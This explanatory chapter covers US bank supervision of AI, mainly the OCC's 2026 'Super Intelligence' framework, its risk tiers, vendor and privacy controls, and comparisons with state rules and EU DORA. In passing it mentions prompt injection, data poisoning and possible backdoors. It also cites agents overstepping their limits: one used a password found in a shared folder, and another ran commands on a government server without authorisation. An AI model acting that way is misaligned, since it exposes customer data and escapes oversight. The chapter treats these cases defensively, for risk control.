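A bank might use a model to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. Under SR 11-7, the bank had to show that the model's logic made sense, for example why a missed instalment should raise the estimate and by how much. It also had to show that the data was accurate and suited to its own borrowers, and compare the estimates with actual defaults. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default probability of 3%, the bank would expect about 300 defaults, and 450 would suggest that the model was seriously underestimating the risk. Someone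 competent who had not built the model had to challenge it, and the bank had to keep monitoring it while it was in use.

A rented language model fits this approach badly. The bank doesn't have the weights, and couldn't read a rule from them if it did. The provider usually keeps the training data secret, and may replace the model a month after the bank has tested it. The model's text is hard to score because two quite different answers to a customer's question may both be right. SR 11-7 let a bank rely more on testing a bought model's outputs when the vendor kept its code secret, but that works best for a product that does one job and rarely changes.

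Accuracy tests also miss many data leaks. If an assistant tells a stranger a customer's correct balance, comparing the answer with the bank's records would show no error.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers the default model in the example, but not an AI assistant that drafts letters to defaulters.

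The agencies also made the guidance less strict. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. They said they would soon ask the public for information about how banks use AI.

The American Banker opinion article *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the OCC was right to stop applying rules that didn't fit, because the uncertainty was slowing careful deployment, but that it was dangerous to put nothing in their place. Examiners would still ask a bank how it tested and monitored its language models, but the bank would no longer know what a good answer was. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. A bank might therefore be wary of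 treating any supervisory document as optional.

Consumer protection law, privacy law and general guidance on suppliers still applied to language models between April and November. But no federal document explained how they applied to an agent with access to a bank's loan system.

### "Super Intelligence" and the status of the new framework

The OCC published its framework on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. It was the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federally licensed branches and agencies of foreign banks.

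The title of the OCC's framework uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, rather than the usual sense of a machine far more capable than any person. Executive Order 14434, published in the Federal Register on 2 October, introduced the term as the government's name for AI. The OCC defines it as the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it includes a program that summarises meetings. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and says a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

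The framework creates no new requirements. The OCC wrote it for examiners and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown notes that the wording is permissive, listing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI agent sends a payment to the wrong person, the bank should treat that as an operational risk, as it would if a clerk had done it.

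An examiner who finds a serious weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank is expected to correct. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that an examiner cannot issue one solely because a bank departs from the framework. Under OCC and FDIC rules that took effect on 2 November, the examiner must find an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets the rules' criteria for material financial risk.

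This could matter for customer data if, for example, an examiner finds that a bank's AI assistant can open files reserved for the fraud team, but nobody has yet misused that access. A possible future violation is not enough for a formal finding, and the financial risk may be hard to demonstrate. The examiner could still rely on existing standards under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which require banks to control access to customer information and to make their service providers protect it by contract. If the bank's controls already fall short of those standards, the examiner can cite a violation without using the framework.

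### Six pillars and a testable purpose

The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components, grouped under six "pillars." "Purpose" covers what the bank allows a system to do, and "risk" covers what would happen if it went wrong. "Control" covers preventing harmful actions, and "oversight" covers who watches the system and is accountable for it. "Resilience" covers containment and recovery, and "assurance" covers evidence that the controls still work.

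Under the first pillar, according to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that banks state a system's limits in terms that somebody can test. "Supports loan servicing" is too vague to test. A better statement would be that the assistant may read only the loan file of the customer whom the employee is serving and may draft a reply, but may not change a payment date. An engineer can then request another customer's file through the assistant and check that the software blocks the request.

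The OCC also tells examiners that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This would apply to the imagined agent in the last section, which used a password it found in a shared folder to produce a correct list for its user. A bank that checked only the agent's results would have found nothing wrong.

### Customer data and privacy

The component on data covers what a bank puts into an AI system and what the system creates. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists prompts, outputs, logs and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent passages in a retrieval index). A bank that records only its original customer files would miss all of these. An employee's question may name a customer, the answer may contain her balance, and the log may keep both after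 the bank has closed her account.

For privacy, an examiner may look at whether the bank gives the system only the data it needs, how long each copy is kept, whether the vendor may use the data and whether the data crosses a border. Morrison Foerster says the bank may revisit these checks when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. In the Dragos experiment, resellers of a Chinese lab's models sent parts of some prompts to China, so a bank that checked only its direct supplier's address could miss that its data was going abroad.

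According to National Law Review, the OCC also recognises that a system may retain or reproduce customer information, or infer facts it was not given. An assistant that reads a customer's card payments might infer that she is having cancer treatment, even if no bank file records this. Ordinary permission checks control which files the assistant opens but not what it infers from them, so the bank may have to withhold some payment details from the assistant or limit the questions staff can ask.

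### Vendors and the companies behind them

A bank remains accountable for an AI system that someone else builds or runs. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says examiners may also look at "fourth parties", the suppliers of a bank's suppliers. For example, a company that sells complaint-handling software to a bank may send each complaint to a language model run by another company, which has no contract with the bank.

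Banks may want advance notice of changes to a model and the right to test, restrict or stop using it, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. Notice matters because a vendor can add an AI feature to a product the bank already uses and may have approved years earlier as a simple database.

Contracts protect data only to a limited extent. A contract can require a provider to report a breach, but the provider can't report one it doesn't know about. In the Dragos experiment, the three hosting companies that attackers entered didn't know until Dragos told them. A small bank also has little power to negotiate with a large AI company, and may have to accept the standard terms or find another supplier.

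Some agents belong to neither the bank nor its vendors. A customer may give her own AI agent her bank password and ask it to pay her bills. The agent can read everything she can, but the bank did not choose it and can't inspect it. If she disputes a payment it makes, the rules on electronic transfers do not fully settle whether she authorised it. Crowell & Moring report that some banks restrict agents' use of customers' credentials and others are revising their customer agreements.

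### Cybersecurity, and agents that fail while running normally

The OCC's list of attacks includes data poisoning and prompt injection, the technique behind EchoLeak. The OCC also counts an agent's permissions among the things an attacker can exploit. Its suggested controls include least privilege, limits on how fast an agent may act, and "circuit breaker" software that automatically halts the agent when something crosses a threshold.

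Limiting how many files an AI agent can open per hour can reduce a leak even when the bank has not detected the attack. If an agent normally opens 40 customer files an hour, the bank could cap it at 60. Someone who steered the agent for eight hours would then reach at most 480 files, out of perhaps a million. Those 480 customers' data could still leak, and a thief could stay below the cap for weeks, so the bank would also need to notice unusual choices of file.

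Most monitoring in banks is meant to detect systems that stop working. An AI agent may send customer data to the wrong place without causing an error or an outage. The OCC therefore suggests that banks plan for incorrect operation as well as for failure. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes how a bank might then respond, by identifying every affected customer, assessing the harm to each, and having someone independent verify that it has put things right. This works well for an incorrect fee, which the bank can refund. After a data disclosure, the bank can warn customers and change their account numbers, but it can't undo the disclosure.

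### Testing and human control

Validating a language model once, before launch, may not be enough, because its answers vary and its behaviour can change with a new prompt or a vendor's update, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The tests the OCC mentions include deliberate attacks by a "red team" and using one language model to grade another's answers.

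Automatic grading lets a bank check many thousands of answers that it could not afford to have people read. But the grader can miss problems a person would catch, and an attacker may be able to mislead it with the same text that misled the assistant. The bank would need staff to grade a sample of the same answers to find out how often the automatic grader is wrong.

Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Data leaks belong with the rare events, because an assistant can perform very well on average and still leak data every month.

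The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each of an AI agent's actions before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who watches the agent act by itself and can step in. In either case, the reviewer needs enough expertise, information, time and authority to stop the agent. Crowell & Moring quote the OCC as warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click".

A bank can check this by calculating how much time the employee has for each approval. An employee who must approve 600 payments in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, with no breaks. That may be enough to compare a name and an amount with an invoice, but not to find out whether the invoice is genuine. Approval records would show how long each decision took and how many payments the employee rejected. If the employee approved all 600 in a few seconds each, an examiner would have good reason to treat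 the agent as running without approval.

### What explainability means to an examiner

Explainability is one of seven factors in the OCC's method for classifying risk. This factor measures whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough to meet the bank's legal duties. The OCC's example, according to Legal 500, is the "adverse action notice" that a lender sends when it refuses credit. US law entitles the applicant to the specific main reasons that the lender actually relied on for the refusal.

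The bank doesn't need to understand the model's calculation to meet this duty, but it needs more than a plausible reason from the model. Repeating the request with one fact changed, as described earlier, would give better evidence. Letting a conventional scoring model make the decision is safer still, because the bank can read how much each factor counted. The language model would then only collect documents and draft the letter.

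After a leak, an investigator mostly needs records of what the agent did, and ordinary software can keep them even if no one understands how the model works.

### Applying the four tiers

The OCC sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Its main principle is that controls should increase with the consequences of failure, and that a system's independence and how much human oversight it has matter more than its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

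The table condenses the version that Crowell & Moring reproduce.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy; hard to reverse; high impact on customers or finances | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, releasing payments held for suspected fraud |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a person monitors it; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers, handling money-laundering alerts |
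| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summarising internal documents for credit memos, research with an agent |
| 4, low | No exposure of customer or financial data; no direct action; a person fully controls it | Internal productivity tools, general coding help, general staff questions |

The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier, so a bank and its examiner may reasonably disagree about a particular system.

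A drafting assistant with no customer data belongs in Tier 4. It can write a poor memo, but an employee reads the memo before using it. The assistant would hold customer data, and no longer belong in Tier 4, if an employee pasted in a complaint letter or the bank connected it to staff mailboxes. To prevent this, the bank would have to leave it unconnected and use data-loss prevention software to block account numbers.

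A service assistant that reads accounts is harder to assign to a tier. If it writes to customers by itself, it resembles the OCC's Tier 2 example of messages sent by an agent. If an employee approves every answer, it looks more like Tier 3, but Tier 3 is for uses with limited data sensitivity, and account histories are among the most sensitive records a bank has. Tier 2 therefore seems the better choice in both cases. Tier 1 is also arguable, because disclosure is irreversible and a flaw could affect every customer whose account the assistant can open. The OCC's Tier 1 examples are about payments, credit, fraud and markets, which may lead banks to underrate the risk of systems that can only read data.

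An agent that makes payments by itself belongs in Tier 1, even if the program is simple. The bank can reduce the possible harm with limits that ordinary software enforces. If the software limits the agent to $500 per payment and 20 payments an hour, the losses cannot exceed $10,000 an hour, whatever the model does. If the agent can pay only companies that the customer has paid before, a thief can't easily direct the money to himself. The bank might argue for Tier 2 if an employee actually reviews each payment before approving it.

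Steptoe notes that changing an agent's authority or its access to customer information can change the risk even if the model stays the same. A bank that classifies a system only when it buys a new model would miss such a change. For example, giving the drafting assistant access to the customer database moves it up at least one tier.

### Does the approach work without understanding the model?

The best argument for judging AI by its consequences is that banks can do it now, without waiting for better tools to look inside models. For example, a bank can revoke an agent's credential for the payment system, and that protection will still hold if the model later turns out to have a backdoor.

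The approach also focuses effort on systems whose failure would hurt customers. Examining every staff chatbot as closely as an AI agent that makes payments would take time away from checking the agent. It might also discourage banks from using AI to detect fraud, which benefits customers.

Its main weakness is that a bank has to know what a system can reach and do before it can judge the consequences, and several of the earlier cases began with a mistake about this. An office assistant like Copilot seems to fit the description "internal productivity tool", which is a Tier 4 example. Before EchoLeak, few people would have listed loading pictures as a way Copilot could disclose data.

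The Medicare case is harder to handle under the framework. OpenAI gave its agent a question about public statistics, and a bank might well have classed the same job as research with an agent, in Tier 3. The agent then ran commands on a government server. Nobody had granted it that access, so a list of the agent's permissions would not have included the server. A bank can partly correct for this by classifying an agent by everything its network connection allows, including sites and passwords it might find, rather than by its assigned task. This would move many research agents up a tier, unless the bank restricted their connections.

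Some systems may have no tier, because a bank can't classify a language model it doesn't know its staff are using. The inventory the OCC suggests is therefore at least as important as the tiers.

Risks can also accumulate across systems. If a bank has thirty assistants in Tier 3 and all of them send prompts to the same host, one break-in there could expose customer data from all thirty. The OCC says it is not implying that banks must add up AI risk across the whole bank. Its framework covers vendor concentration and dependencies between systems, so an examiner can raise the problem, but someone has to look beyond the thirty separate classifications to see it.

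The framework is also not binding, so a bank could ignore it without breaking any rule. Critics can object to this, but detailed binding rules would be difficult to keep current. Three people familiar with bank examinations told Reuters in June, as CNA reported, that AI was moving far faster than regulators could learn about it and write rules. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and expects to update it regularly, which is much easier with guidance than with a regulation.

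That is a good reason not to fix the tiers in law, but a less convincing reason to leave everything voluntary, because some duties would become outdated only slowly. For example, a requirement to keep a list of AI systems, the data each can reach and the credentials each holds would make sense for almost any technology. It would also supply the information that the rest of the OCC's approach depends on.

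### What supervisors have been asking banks

Examiners were asking banks about AI months before the OCC published its framework. By June 2026, according to CNA, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked who had authority to shut down a system, whether subcontractors met the bank's own security standards, and what the bank would do if it had to leave a vendor after a breach. One source said AI came up in every examination.

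By October the questions had moved towards AI agents. According to a later Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC asked large, mid-sized and smaller banks what limits they place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, and whether the bank can track and audit the agents' decisions. The agencies asked in writing and in conversation.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the agencies did not confirm either one. But the questions they describe closely match the framework that the OCC published three weeks after the second report, which makes the accounts more credible. The questions also weaken the objection that the framework has no force, because a bank that can't tell its examiner how to shut down its payment agent has a problem even if no rule requires a shutdown switch.

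The reports contain much less about the answers. Nobody has published figures on how many American banks could list their agents' permissions or stop an agent promptly. The closest evidence is from the euro area, where supervisors were asking banks to map their use of AI, including at their suppliers, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One of Reuters' sources said significant gaps remained at some firms.

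### State examiners and the European Union

Many American banks have a state charter and answer to both state and federal regulators. In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state regulators, released its own framework for supervising AI. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) describes a working manual with opening questions, lists of documents to request, examination procedures and a guide to identifying high-risk uses. The framework calls for closer scrutiny of AI agents and third-party AI, and also covers nonbank financial firms.

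The CSBS can't make law, so a firm's duties towards customer data still come from federal and state rules. Some states have added expectations. Connecticut's banking department plans to review how firms govern AI, including their data security. Michigan expects financial firms that use AI to have a written programme for it, and encourages even firms that don't use it to set a policy on employees' use. With such a policy, staff at a firm with no approved assistant would at least know whether they may use public chatbots.

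The European Union has more binding rules on technology suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers digital services in general, so it applies to a rented language model much as it does to cloud storage. A bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and report major incidents, normally within 24 hours of learning about them.

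DORA also requires those contracts to name the countries where the supplier will process and store data, and the supplier must tell the bank before changing those locations. The contracts must include terms on keeping the data confidential and guarantee that the bank can recover its data if the supplier fails or the contract ends. For services that support critical or important functions, the bank must also have the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving it.

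| | OCC framework | CSBS framework | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Federal examiners of national banks | State examiners | Financial firms, their suppliers and EU supervisors |
| Binding on banks? | No | No | Yes |
| Requirements for customer data | None of its own; suggests that examiners consider access, retention, deletion and vendors' use | None that bind a firm by themselves; existing federal and state law applies | Contracts must name the locations, protect confidentiality and guarantee the data's return |

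EU authorities can also supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses a model through one of those clouds, the cloud company is supervised, but the model's developer may not be. US regulators have a related power under the Bank Service Company Act to examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks.

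DORA would have given a European bank a stronger position in some of the cases that Dragos found. For example, Novita mistakenly sent some requests to MiniMax's own service for more than five months. A bank with a DORA contract could have pointed to a written promise about where its data would go, and might have had the right to audit the route. The promise would not have prevented the error, and the bank would still have needed a canary or an audit to discover it. DORA also does little about a model that shows a branch clerk the fraud team's file, because the data stays with the agreed supplier in the agreed country.
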